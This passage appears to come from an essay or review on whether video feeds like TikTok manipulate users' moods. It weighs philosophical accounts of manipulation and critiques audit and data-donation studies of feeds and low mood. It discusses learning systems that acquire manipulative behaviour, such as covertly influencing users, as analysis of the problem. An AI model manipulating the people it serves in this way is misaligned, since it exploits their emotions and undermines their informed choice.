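The philosopher Robert Noggle compares manipulation to operating someone's "psychological levers". He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. For example, a belief should follow the evidence, and fear should be in proportion to danger. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of what the manipulator takes these ideals to be. Unlike Wood's account, Noggle's defines manipulation by the state of mind the influencer intends to produce, so an emotional appeal need not be manipulative. A friend who makes someone angry about a real injustice is helping her feel what the situation calls for.

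Whether an emotion fits its object depends on both its kind and its degree. In an example from Wildman and colleagues, indignation fits a grave political injustice, but lasting outrage is excessive if the wrong was small and the people responsible have made amends. They apply the same idea to the 2014 Facebook experiment. Someone who grew sad because the researchers had removed cheerful posts was responding appropriately to what she saw, but her sadness was not fully fitting because what she saw misrepresented how her friends were doing.

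The user has lost a relationship, so grief fits, and on this view nothing has gone wrong if the monologue makes her cry about it. The gloom that spreads over everything else is harder to assess, because a mood isn't about anything in particular, so there is nothing for it to fit. It might still be too deep or last too long for her circumstances, or depend on a false picture. By Sunday, she may feel that all relationships end badly, partly because her feed shows few that don't. That resembles the misrepresentation in the Facebook case, except that nobody has promised her a fair sample of other people's relationships.

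A fitting state can also come about in a bad way. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines that Othello's wife really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he can still complain about how Iago brought him to it. Noggle's account can handle this case if Iago thought she was faithful, because he was then trying to produce a belief he took to be false. The account works less well for an influencer who sincerely holds a bad standard. If a campaigner thinks everyone should constantly despair about the world, then by his own standard he isn't leading anyone astray.

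Anne Barnhill's version avoids this difficulty by leaving out the influencer's view. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that they fall short of such ideals, typically in ways that aren't in their self-interest. She leaves open whether manipulation has to be intentional. If it doesn't, the app could manipulate the user by making her gloomier than her week warrants, even if nobody at the company had considered that effect.

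### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulative conduct as a kind of negligence. A manipulator chooses a method because it gets someone to believe, feel or want something, not because it reveals reasons to that person. Klenk compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. Even Iago, who plans carefully, is negligent in this sense, because he cares about Othello's reasons only so far as they make Othello behave as he wants.

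This matters for an app that isn't designed to change anyone's mood. Its ranking formula has terms for finishing, liking and returning, but none for whether a video helps the user understand her situation. The app ranked the monologue first because people like her finish it. A friend might have recommended the same video because the man says something useful about the first month alone, and on Klenk's account only the friend has taken the necessary care. The app can therefore count as manipulating her mood even if the video's effect on her mood played no part in the ranking. It would not count as manipulating her on an account that requires someone to intend the change in mood.

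Critics might say this account covers far too much, since flirting, sulking to get a partner's attention and experimenting on a consenting volunteer all seem to involve choosing what works. Klenk replies that if such conduct does result in manipulated behaviour, it involves some injustice, but that the injustice can be trivial and the conduct permissible, even welcome. This reply protects the account, but if one can always find a small injustice after deciding that a case is manipulation, the injustice doesn't help one to decide.

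Music is again a difficult case. A composer chooses a minor key because it saddens people, and few listeners expect a melody to reveal reasons. Klenk's argument relies on norms that require people to attend to others' reasons when they deal with them, and one could say that no such norm applies at a concert. Whether the app is manipulative would then depend on whether its feed is more like a concert, which people attend for the effect, or more like advice about what is worth their time. The feeds of TikTok and its competitors have elements of both.

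Klenk also separates what a manipulator does from what happens to the victim. He holds that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever the source. If Iago had been a robot, Othello's jealousy would have been just as defective. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, applies this to systems that recognise emotions, with the demanding requirement that the injustice cause mental states the person would not otherwise have had. On Farina's version, the videos didn't manipulate the user if an email from her former partner would have kept her just as low without them, even if the videos were the actual cause.

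Farina contrasts manipulation with a text message from a friend inviting you for a morning run. You have told her that you would like to run more, but not alone. Her message influences you, but you know that this is why she sent it. The user can't see why the monologue came first on Friday. An explanation such as "because you replayed a similar one" would be a step towards letting her see the reasons too.

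### Reflection and consent

In the Harvard Gazette piece, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that "fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He says manipulators exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term. He likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one finds him a new book on constitutional law, but he worries about algorithms that exploit those weaknesses.

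Sunstein doesn't think every influence must engage reflection. Cheering someone up with a smile, for example, is normally fine. His account therefore needs a way to determine how much reflection a situation calls for, and Wildman and colleagues argue that it lacks one. Requiring more reflection where an influence is likely to do serious harm wouldn't explain why cheering someone up with a comforting falsehood seems wrong even when it harms nobody. A defender could reply that the falsehood exploits the person's lack of information, but that moves the account closer to the view that manipulation is trickery.

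Another approach is to ask what the person would endorse on reflection. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, uses Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are for things, and second-order desires, which are about what one wants to want. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people would endorse. The user's two viewings show that the monologue held her attention, but not whether she wanted it to.

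But she might endorse it. Suppose she decides on Monday that the man with the divorce helped her face what had happened, and she is glad she watched him even though he made her sadder. On this view, the app hasn't manipulated her, at least with that video. Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves by leading them to question who they are, but that unexplained ones may mislead them. A user who sees only grief in her feed may wrongly conclude that she is a gloomy person.

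To find out what users endorse, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform ask them how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They warn that a company may not want to respect the answers, and that some answers may not deserve respect. A user's answers may also depend on her mood. During a gloomy weekend she may endorse sad videos because nothing else feels true, but a week later she may be appalled by them, and it is not obvious which answer should count.

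According to Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't assent is being coerced. The claim about coercion is doubtful, because under the definition they take from Wood, the coercer leaves only one acceptable choice. A user who notices the sad videos, dislikes them and keeps scrolling can still close the app, so she isn't coerced. She also knows about the influence and doesn't assent to it, so she doesn't fit well into any of their categories.

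Whether an influence on someone's mood is manipulative also depends on what the person has agreed to. Farina mentions people who can't control an intense emotion and would welcome a system that warned them or steered them away from it. Opening a video app doesn't imply that someone has agreed to let it influence their mood in this way.

Wildman and colleagues think that describing the problem as manipulation leaves out a further wrong, which they call affective powerlessness. Two lovers have great power over each other's feelings, but a platform can affect its users' feelings without their having any such power in return. Users can leave, but a 2020 survey report put average time on social media at 2 hours 24 minutes a day, and in Myanmar Facebook was for many people the only internet tool available. Where people or companies control that power, the complaint is about domination, which can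 exist even if they never use the power. To establish domination, one would have to show what a platform could do to people's moods and how little say they have, but not necessarily that it had made anyone sadder.

### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

Marcia Baron argues that manipulation, like many crimes, requires a certain state of mind. The manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something, and must show too little concern for her as someone who makes her own decisions. He needn't think of himself as manipulating. Carroll and colleagues summarise this as having an aim and being reckless about how one achieves it. Kate Manne adds that the intention can be unconscious. In her example, a woman sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, without consciously wanting them to feel guilty.

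On this view, an app without intentions can't manipulate anyone, so people who say it does must mean that its designers or owners do. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) calls this explanation reasonable but limited, because learning systems often behave in ways their makers never intended. It gives the hypothetical example of an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them. The algorithm learns to show extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because both fascinated and frightened viewers keep watching. Some of these viewers seem to have been manipulated, even though the engineer didn't intend it.

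The designers-only view covers more cases than this example suggests. On Baron's account, a company that intends to keep people watching and doesn't care how may be a manipulator, even if it doesn't foresee the propaganda or know anything about moods. But the account still requires someone to have an aim and the wrong attitude. An engineer who took every reasonable precaution would not have been reckless or manipulated anyone, even if the videos had the same effect.

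Removing the requirement of intention creates the opposite problem, because too many influences then count as manipulation. In Pepp, Sterken and colleagues' chapter "Manipulative machines", a man called Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around alcohol. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and longing for their drunken evenings makes him want to buy a drink. The stranger has influenced his feelings in a way that bypasses reason and isn't good for him, but nobody would say that the stranger manipulated him. Similarly, a streak of mud can frighten a superstitious woman who mistakes it for a crack in the pavement, but the mud doesn't manipulate her.

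Pepp and colleagues solve this by counting a feature or action as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the relevant influence on people. The stranger's appearance doesn't meet this condition, since its effect on Daniel isn't why the stranger looks that way. Advertisers' jingles do meet it, since advertisers keep repeating them because repetition makes people buy things. Joan's gifts also meet it, since she gives them partly because they tend to make relatives feel guilty. An algorithm's choices can meet it too, if training has favoured them for their effect on people.

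The condition is only part of a definition, but it is surprisingly strict about moods. The app ranked the monologue first because it tends to keep people watching, so the app may meet the condition for manipulating the user's attention. It meets the condition for manipulating her mood only if the monologue's effect on mood helps to explain its rank. The effect must serve as a means to some end, but no mind has to intend this. For instance, training might have favoured sad videos because they kept people low and low people watched more.

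Pepp and colleagues accept that the word "manipulation" may not already mean this. Calling machines manipulative might be loose talk, like saying that a washing machine has decided to play pranks, but it could still help us criticise and regulate the people who build them. Or we might revise the concept to suit our purposes, the option they find most promising. If the purpose is to prevent harm, it makes sense to pick out sources that produce an influence repeatedly because it works, and to ignore chance influences such as mud. If the concept doesn't require intentions, regulators also don't have to guess at people's states of mind.

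One danger of saying that an app can manipulate is that companies could blame their algorithms. The Cardiff piece, which presents the same view, answers that companies must take precautions before they release a system that might manipulate. Carroll and colleagues also hold designers responsible for a system's safety, however unpredictable it is.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems vary, and find problems with each. They don't choose a single definition.

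A system can have an incentive to influence people and never act on it. Whether it has one depends partly on how much power it has over people and how far ahead it optimises. Finding incentives also requires a model that separates, for example, the user's beliefs from her preferences, and a trained system may not divide the world that way. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn, so removing them could help even if they aren't part of the definition of manipulation.

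They use "intent" to mean that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. Researchers have proposed formal tests for both incentive and intent, but they don't agree on how to measure intent or how much of it should count. Leaving intent out would also cause a problem, because some accidents would then count as manipulation. For example, an app trying out videos at random to learn about its users might do something covert and harmful that also happened to raise its reward.

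Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The user knows that an app chose the monologue. She may not know that the app counts replaying a video as interest, what engineers trained the model to predict, or what sad videos do to people in her state. The engineers may not understand the system well enough to explain it to her. Carroll and colleagues see no general answer to which of these things she would have to know for the influence not to be covert. Asking her whether the system changed her behaviour is unreliable, because people tend to say yes when a researcher asks.

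Harm seems to be the reason to care about manipulation at all, but some manipulation may benefit people, as when a hidden nudge leads someone to eat better. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to a feed, one has to say what "without it" means and which changes are bad. Suppose a feed's videos make a user sad for a week but less likely to go back to a man who treated her badly. Measuring her mood can't determine whether the videos harmed her.

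The axes explain why two people can agree on all the facts about a feed and still disagree about manipulation. One may think that harm is essential and intent irrelevant, and the other the reverse. Anne Barnhill, in another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, suggests spending less effort on whether an influence really is manipulation. She would ask what worries people when they call it manipulative, and whether they are right to worry. (Laws draw the line differently again.)

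### The accounts applied to the user's bad week

The table compares two companies. Suppose that in both cases the sad videos keep the user's mood low and she doesn't know this. Company A ranks videos only by how likely she is to watch them, ignoring their effect on her mood. Company B has found that people in a low mood scroll longer, and chooses videos to keep her low. The last column lists what an investigator would have to show about mood before applying the account's own conditions.

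| Account | Company A: ranks only for watching | Company B: ranks to keep her low | What must be shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, because nobody intends the effect on her mood | Yes, if it exploits a weakness and affects her decisions | Tracking, if her low mood is the weakness; influence; instrumental use |
| Bypassing reason (Wood) | Yes, if gloom disrupts how she would choose to decide | Yes, on the same condition | Influence |
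| Changing how pleasant an option feels (Fischer) | No, because the change is not intentional | Yes, if it makes watching more appealing, though not necessarily wrong | Influence; instrumental use |
| Trying to make feelings fall short (Noggle) | No, because nobody is trying to | Yes, if the company thinks her gloom unwarranted | Instrumental use; influence only if the attempt must succeed |
| Making feelings fall short (Barnhill, without intention) | Yes, if her gloom is excessive and bad for her | Yes, on the same condition | Influence |
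| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if a feed owes her attention to reasons | Yes, on the same condition | Influence |
| Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | Yes, if it exploits her ignorance or short-term focus | Yes, and more clearly | Influence |
| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | The company may manipulate her; the app cannot without intentions | The company does; the app cannot without intentions | Influence |
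| Influence explains the choice (Pepp and colleagues) | No for her mood, perhaps for her attention | Yes, if the influence is also of a defective kind | Influence; instrumental use |

Tracking appears only once in the last column. On most of these accounts, an app could manipulate moods by showing everyone the same grim videos, so proof that the user's feed followed her mood would do little to show manipulation. Proof that the feed influenced her mood would help more. It would be enough to begin an argument about Company A on the accounts of Wood, Barnhill, Klenk, Sunstein and Baron, but each account also depends on something that measuring mood can't establish, such as what the company owed her or whether it was reckless.

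Proof of instrumental use matters most to Susser and colleagues, Fischer, Noggle, and Pepp and colleagues. Company A could keep millions of people in a low mood for years without meeting their conditions for manipulation. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to prefer an account based on carelessness, while anyone who thinks Company A is merely negligent, and that manipulation is a worse and more specific charge, has a reason to keep the requirement of instrumental use.

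## Testing whether a feed tracks low mood

A feed can track a user's low mood only if the mood changes what she does in the app and the app changes her feed in response. Researchers outside the platforms have two main ways to test this. In a sock-puppet audit, they run automated accounts that behave in fixed ways and record what the feed shows each one. In a data donation study, users download their own usage records and give them to researchers, who compare the records with what those users report about their mood or health.

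Surveys that count how many people have seen upsetting content don't test whether a feed tracks low mood. Hedrih (2026), in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*, reports that about one in three English secondary school students had come across self-harm content in the past month, typically in their feeds and mostly without looking for it. That is a safety problem, but the figure would be the same if feeds showed such posts to a third of students regardless of their mood.

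### Bots and donated records

The designer of a sock-puppet audit has to decide how old the accounts are, what user age and country they list, and whether the bots watch, like, follow or search. The audit also needs a way to label videos as sad, and recent audits usually use a language model for this. It also needs a comparison, such as a second group of bots that behave differently. Because the auditor controls the bots' behaviour, any difference between the feeds of two otherwise identical groups must come from that behaviour or from chance.

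But a bot has no mood, so an audit can show how a feed responds to an account that lingers on sad videos, but not whether people linger on them when they are low. Evidence for that has to come from people, and it is mixed. In *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content* (Hasan, Epping and colleagues, 2025), 838 people used an imitation of Twitter, and those with more symptoms of depression tended to prefer posts that expressed distorted, overly negative thoughts. *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health* (Russell, 2026) describes research in which lonely college students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse, while depressed or anxious students tended to choose media that might cheer them up. If both findings are right, a feed that follows behaviour closely could become sadder for some unhappy users and lighter for others. A test that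 measures only whether unhappy people see more sad videos on average could then miss the tracking.

Donated records come from real people, whose moods can be measured. The researcher chooses whom to recruit, how to classify the videos, and how to measure mood, which could be by diagnosis, a questionnaire about the past fortnight, or experience sampling, in which people report their current mood several times a day. But donated records mix the person's choices with the system's. If the user's records contain 60 break-up videos, the app may have recommended them because she replayed one on Friday, or she may have searched for them or followed the man who posts about his divorce. People willing to hand over a month of viewing records may also differ from other users.

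A bot audit therefore tests whether behaviour changes the feed, and a donation study tests whether people in different moods have different feeds. One could combine them by giving bots real people's viewing histories and having them follow a fixed rule. This would show what the system does next without any further choices by the person.

### Thirty simulated users on TikTok

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, carried out an audit of this kind at the University of California, Los Angeles. They created 30 TikTok accounts and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help, using phrases such as "depression help". Each account made two searches and watched seven videos after each one.

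The bots then scrolled through 40 videos a day. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, used a screenshot and the accompanying text to classify each video as about mental health or not. The video kept playing while this happened, which took around seven seconds. "Engaged" bots then watched the mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the others, while "avoidant" bots did the reverse. "Passive" bots watched every video for six to eight seconds. No bot liked a video or followed anyone. Each combination of search and viewing pattern had five accounts, and the accounts collected 8,727 videos in total.

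The table gives the average share of videos that the model classified as about mental health. The figures in brackets are roughly corrected for labelling errors, as explained below.

| Viewing pattern | After distress searches | After help searches |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45% (39%) | 45% (39%) |
| Passive | 20% (10%) | 16% (6%) |
| Avoidant | 13% (2%) | 11% (0%) |

On the first day, mental-health videos made up a similar share of what each account saw. That share then rose for several days in the engaged accounts before levelling off. In the other accounts, it dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low.

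The wording of the searches had little effect on how many mental-health videos the accounts received, but it did affect which kind. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos, such as professional advice and coping strategies, than potentially harmful ones. Engaged accounts that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. Accounts with every viewing pattern received some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

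So the feed responded mainly to watch time and much less to expressed need. Asking for help led to the same amount of mental-health content as expressing loneliness when viewing patterns were the same. For the user with the bad week, replaying the monologue may have shaped her feed more than typing "how to get over a break-up" would have.

However, the audit tested searching far less than watching. Each bot searched twice on a single day but sent a signal through its watch time 40 times a day for a week. A person who searches for help every night might get a different result. Both sets of phrases also raised depression or mental health, so the audit compared two ways of introducing much the same topic.

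### How labelling errors affect the result

To check the language model, Jamie and colleagues had one person label a random sample of 100 videos. The model flagged every video that this person labeled as about mental health (100% recall), but only 63% of the videos it flagged had that label (63% precision). The researchers had told the model to include doubtful cases.

The effect of this can be estimated. Across the whole audit, the model flagged about 25% of videos. If 63% of those flags were right, about 16% of all videos were truly about mental health and 9% were false alarms. The false alarms came from the remaining 84% of videos, so the model wrongly flagged about 11% of videos on other subjects. It would therefore report 11% for a feed with no mental-health videos at all. If t is the true share of mental-health videos, the share it reports is

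reported share = t + 0.11 × (1 − t)

Solving this for t gives the figures in brackets in the table. They are approximate, because the 63% is based on at most a few dozen flagged videos and the error rate may have differed between groups.

The correction slightly widens the gap between engaged and avoidant accounts, which supports the main result. But it weakens Jamie and colleagues' argument that a single search leaves a "lasting footprint". They base this on the fact that avoidant accounts never stopped seeing mental-health videos, but most or all of the 11–13% that those accounts saw could be false alarms. Every account also made the searches, so the audit didn't test what TikTok would show a new account that had searched for nothing.

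Another problem is that the same model steered the bots and scored their feeds. When it misclassified a video about, say, exam stress as one about mental health, an engaged bot watched that video for longer, and TikTok presumably learned to show more like it. The model would then have misclassified the new videos in the same way and counted them as further evidence of tracking. Scoring the feeds with a second, independent classifier would help to separate real tracking from these errors.

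The results on harmful videos are less reliable than those on volume. The model was worse at distinguishing harmful from supportive videos than at recognising mental-health content. The appendix also reports that 22.5% of all videos shown to engaged accounts were potentially harmful, but that 42.4% of the videos in their feeds were. These figures can't both be right, because about 40 of the 42 videos in an average session came from the feed.

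### How quickly a feed picks up an interest

The user's feed changed between Friday night and Sunday. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a feed could plausibly change this quickly, although none of the study's bots looked for sad videos. Twelve looked for gaming videos, twelve for food videos and twelve for both. When a language model judged that a video matched a bot's interest, the bot watched it again, liked it and followed its creator.

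Baumann and colleagues used a statistical method for detecting abrupt changes to find when TikTok began to recommend many more matching videos. This happened after an average of about 66 videos for the gaming bots, 93 for the bots with both interests and 140 for the food bots. At an average of 20 seconds per video, 66 videos take 22 minutes and 140 take 47. The user presses no buttons, so TikTok might need longer to learn about her, but she could easily watch several hundred videos over a weekend.

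The audit also had better comparisons than a simple before and after. Baumann and colleagues compared each gaming bot's final rate of gaming videos with its own rate before the abrupt change and with the food bots' rate, both of which were far lower. Over the whole experiment, gaming videos made up 67% of the gaming bots' feeds, and food videos made up 52% of the food bots' feeds.

The bots with both interests treated gaming and food videos alike, but their feeds settled at about 49% gaming and 18% food, according to a simple statistical model. Perhaps TikTok has more gaming videos to offer, or gaming videos hold other people's attention better. Either way, the speed and strength of the feed's response depend on the subject, so the figures for gaming may not apply to grief.

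### Topic or sadness

A feed full of break-up videos may reflect the user's interest in break-ups, her sadness, or both. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) tried to separate topic from sentiment with *AutoLike*, a method for automatically steering a feed towards chosen content. In the full version, a program learns by trial and error which actions work best, but this would take thousands of videos per experiment, so the researchers used a simpler rule on TikTok. Their bot liked a video if a classifier rated it a good match for the target and skipped it otherwise. It went through at least 100 videos, continuing until it had liked at least four of the last ten, then skipped another 50 to test whether the feed stayed the same. A control account scrolled through 200 videos without liking any.

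When the target was pets, the bot received about three times as many matching videos as the control account, and when it was sports, about twice as many. When the target was sad videos on any subject, the bot's feed did not discernibly differ from the control's, but it did differ when the target combined sadness with a topic. A bot that liked only sad videos about mental health received twice as many of them as the control by the time it met its target, and three times as many by the end. A bot that liked sad videos about cats received about 2.2 times as much sad content overall.

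Le and colleagues suggest that TikTok's system prioritizes topics over sentiment. If so, a user's sadness affects her feed mainly when it is tied to a topic. Someone who is gloomy about nothing in particular, and lingers on a video about a lost dog and then on one about a closed cinema, might leave no pattern that the system can use.

Of these audits, this one comes closest to testing mood separately from topic, but the evidence is weak. Le and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a chance difference between two accounts could hide a real effect or create a false one. Their classifier used captions and transcripts of speech, so it would miss slow piano music or a crying face. It was right about 78% of the time in the researchers' own check, where "negative" videos included angry and violent ones as well as sad ones. If the bot therefore liked videos with no consistent mood, TikTok's failure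 to find a pattern in them is little evidence of how it would treat a person who is consistently drawn to sad ones.

In studies of real people, a feed that responds only to topic can also seem to respond to mood. Imagine 1,000 users, half of whom have just been through a break-up. Of those, 80% are in a low mood, compared with 20% of the others. The app doesn't use mood to choose videos, but 30% of the videos it shows to people with break-ups are sad, compared with 10% for everyone else. On average, sad videos will make up 26% of what users in a low mood see and 14% of what other users see. This feed tracks mood in a loose sense, but a woman who is relieved that her marriage is over gets as many sad videos as one who is heartbroken. To tell whether the feed responds to anything beyond topic, researchers have to compare people who have the same interests but different moods, or the same person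 on different days.

### Feeds of people with eating disorders

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) has the largest collection of donated feeds among these studies. It covers 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, most of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. The researchers looked for four kinds of videos: appearance, dieting, exercise, and "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders. They estimated how likely each person's feed was to deliver such videos and how likely the person was to "like" them.

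Comparing what a feed shows with what the user likes is a way to separate the system's choices from the user's. In an invented example, dieting videos make up 4% of a patient's feed and 1% of a control's, and both people like one in twenty of the dieting videos they see. Because their like rates are the same, a difference in likes can't explain why the patient's feed has four times the share of dieting videos. If the patient also liked them at four times the control's rate, the feed might only be responding to her likes.

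But likes are an incomplete record of what people choose. The user replayed the monologue without pressing like, so a comparison based on likes would count it as something she hadn't asked for. Even if patients' feeds contain far more dieting videos than their likes would suggest, the system may still be responding accurately to how long they watch. The mirror and maker descriptions of the feed differ on whether watching for a long time amounts to wanting more.

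Researchers also have to identify the videos. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this. Participants request their data from TikTok and receive a file with the web address of every video delivered to them. A program then visits those addresses and collects the hashtags. To catch deliberate misspellings that get round TikTok's moderation, the program also looks for hashtags nearly identical to known ones, and a person removes the false matches.

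But a hashtag is only the creator's description of the video. The researchers examined 250 posts with hashtags about eating disorder recovery and found that half contained material that encourages eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. In the records of 42 people with eating disorders, those who received many recovery videos also tended to receive many that promote eating disorders. The correlation between the two counts was 0.91, and 0.81 after allowing for how much each person used TikTok. A study that relied on hashtags could therefore record a feed as encouraging recovery when much of it did the opposite. The same problem arises with sad videos, since a clip tagged #healing might comfort one viewer and upset another.

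Eating disorders are also an easier case than low mood. They are tied to recognisable subjects, such as food and bodies, which a recommender can follow without any sign of how a person feels that day. A patient's feed may differ from a control's even in weeks when she feels well. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a narrative review, notes that most research in this area is cross-sectional, meaning it compares people at a single time. Such research can show that a feed fits a person's condition, but not that it changes when she feels better or worse.

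### Sixty students and their own feeds

A pilot study published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in June 2026 comes closer to the user's situation. According to epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), Carole Leung, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Dallas, and her colleagues recruited 60 young adults from undergraduate psychology courses. The participants' average age was 20, and most were women. Each watched short videos from their own TikTok or Instagram account and from new accounts with no viewing history, which showed what the platforms serve to a generic user.

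The researchers sorted the personal videos by subject. The most common subject, at roughly 20%, was friendships and romantic partners, and they rated each of these videos as positive, neutral or negative. Participants with more symptoms of depression saw fewer positive relationship videos and more negative and neutral ones. This remained true after the researchers accounted for sex and total screen time.

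Electrodes on the scalp recorded frontal alpha asymmetry, which compares activity in the left and right sides of the front of the brain. A tilt to the right is supposed to reflect more negative processing of emotion. Participants with more symptoms showed this tilt while watching the videos recommended to them, but not during the generic ones. Across all participants, though, average brain activity did not differ between the two sets, and people said they liked their own recommendations more.

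The content of the feeds is more relevant to tracking than the brain recordings are. The finding about relationship videos is what one would expect if feeds track low mood. Topic alone is also less likely to explain it, because the researchers compared positive and negative videos on the same broad subject. But that subject includes both wedding proposals and divorces, and someone whose relationship has just ended may watch videos about divorce whether she is miserable or relieved.

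The study has other limits. It compared several categories of video and several brain measurements in only sixty students, so some associations may be due to chance. A questionnaire about depressive symptoms covers more than mood and doesn't show whether a person's feed changes between good and bad weeks. People with more symptoms may also follow different accounts or have different friends who send them videos. The brain measure is weaker evidence than it seems because other researchers have questioned whether frontal alpha asymmetry is a valid and reliable marker of depression. The direction of causation is also unclear, since a feed with fewer happy couples might itself contribute to the symptoms.

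### Mood beyond topic

A better test would follow the same people over several weeks. Each morning, they would report their mood before opening the app, and the researchers would record what the app showed them that day. If a person sees more sad videos on days that began badly than on days that began well, her general interests can't explain the difference, because they are much the same on both. The day's videos can't have caused her morning mood, because she reported it before seeing them. The previous day's videos might have affected both her mood and her feed, so the analysis would have to account for them.

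This would show whether the feed varies with mood, but not how. A platform could go further by checking whether the list of numbers its system uses to represent each user contains information about their mood that can't be inferred from their interest in particular topics.

To find out, an engineer could collect daily mood reports from a few thousand consenting users and save a copy of each user's list of numbers with each report. She would then train two simple models to predict mood. One would use the user's recent topics, the time of day and the amount of use, and the other would use all of these plus the list. She would test both on users left out of the training data. If the simpler model explained 10% of the variation in mood and the fuller one 16%, the list would contain information about mood that the other inputs did not.

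The engineer would need three more checks to interpret that result. If the label "relationships" covers both weddings and divorces, the list may predict mood better than the labels just because it separates the two. She could make the labels finer and see whether the advantage disappears. The list may also distinguish people who are usually gloomy from people who are usually cheerful without reflecting changes in anyone's mood, so she should try to predict how far each person's mood is from their own average. Finally, the list may contain information about mood that doesn't affect the feed. She could remove the part of the list that predicts mood, rank the same videos again, and check whether sad ones move up or down.

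An outsider can't run this test on a deployed feed without the platform's help. Jamie, Baumann, Le, Griffiths and their colleagues saw only which videos the feed showed, and no audit or donated file in these studies includes the system's internal description of the user. The platform already has that description, as a list of numbers, and would only need to ask people how they feel. In the AutoLike study, sadness without a topic made no visible difference, which is a weak reason to expect the fuller model to have little advantage on TikTok.

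### Results that may not last

An audit describes one system over a short period. Platforms change their formulas, as X did when it cut the weight on replies, and creators and fashions change too. Jamie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mosnar and others that revisited earlier TikTok audits and reported that they were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. The audit by Jamie and colleagues lasted a week and used new accounts, and they say its results may not apply to accounts with a long history. A user who has watched comedy for three years might have to watch many more sad videos than a new user before her feed changes.

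Platforms also try to detect bots. TikTok suspended one of the UCLA accounts during the study, and Le and colleagues found that TikTok sometimes stopped their bots from watching more videos. If a platform treats suspected bots differently from people, an audit may measure that treatment. Repeating the audit several times at different times, with accounts of different ages and a control group that does nothing in particular, would show how much of a result is stable.

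Donated data avoid the problem of detection, and the next large study will use them. ConsumerAffairs' *Researchers launch major study into TikTok algorithm’s impact on teens* describes a four-year project led by Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, with Amy Orben of Cambridge and Homa Hosseinmardi, who also worked on the UCLA audit. The team has TikTok archives from more than 10,000 adolescents in the United Kingdom, which show what they watched and posted. With so many people, researchers could compare teenagers with similar interests but different levels of distress. To learn whether a feed changes when a teenager has a bad week, they would also need to know when the bad weeks were.

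## Testing whether the content shown changes mood

A feed full of sad videos can keep a user's mood low only if watching them affects how she feels. Researchers can test this without studying a feed, by giving people different things to read or watch and comparing their moods afterwards. But nobody can observe a mood directly, and each way of measuring one covers a different length of time.

### Sliders, diaries, questionnaires and word counts

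In a momentary rating, a person reports how they feel right now, usually on a slider from "very unhappy" to "very happy". It takes a few seconds and can detect changes within minutes. But straight after a sad video, it may capture a brief emotion rather than a mood. People who rate themselves before and after the video can also guess what the researcher expects, and some will adjust their ratings to match.

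Experience sampling collects a series of such ratings, while diary studies usually collect one each evening. In *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons* (Irmer and Schmiedek, 2026), 200 children aged 10 to 14 reported on 14 evenings how sad, unhappy, miserable or afraid they had felt that day. Repeated reports can show whether a low mood lasts, which a single rating can't. But the children had to sum up a whole day, and the last hour may have influenced their answers. Irmer and Schmiedek also point out that such reports partly reflect how gloomy a person usually is.

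Symptom questionnaires cover longer periods. The PHQ-9, which Hasan and colleagues used alongside their imitation of Twitter, asks how often in the past two weeks someone has had symptoms of depression, such as insomnia or feelings of worthlessness. If the user fills it in on Monday, about twelve of those days came before she saw the monologue. She might also score higher for insomnia just because she scrolls until two in the morning.

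Software can also count the emotional words in what people write. Researchers can do this for millions of people without asking them anything, but people choose their words for an audience. A user at her lowest moment of the week might still type "so happy for you both!" under a friend's engagement photo.

The choice of measure can determine the result. Suppose the monologue lowers the user's mood by 15 points on a 100-point slider, and the effect is gone by breakfast. A rating at midnight would show a large effect, but a diary the next evening would probably show none. If instead each video's effect is too small for a slider to detect, but the effects add up over a month, a questionnaire might be the only measure that detects them.

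### Negative web pages and worse moods

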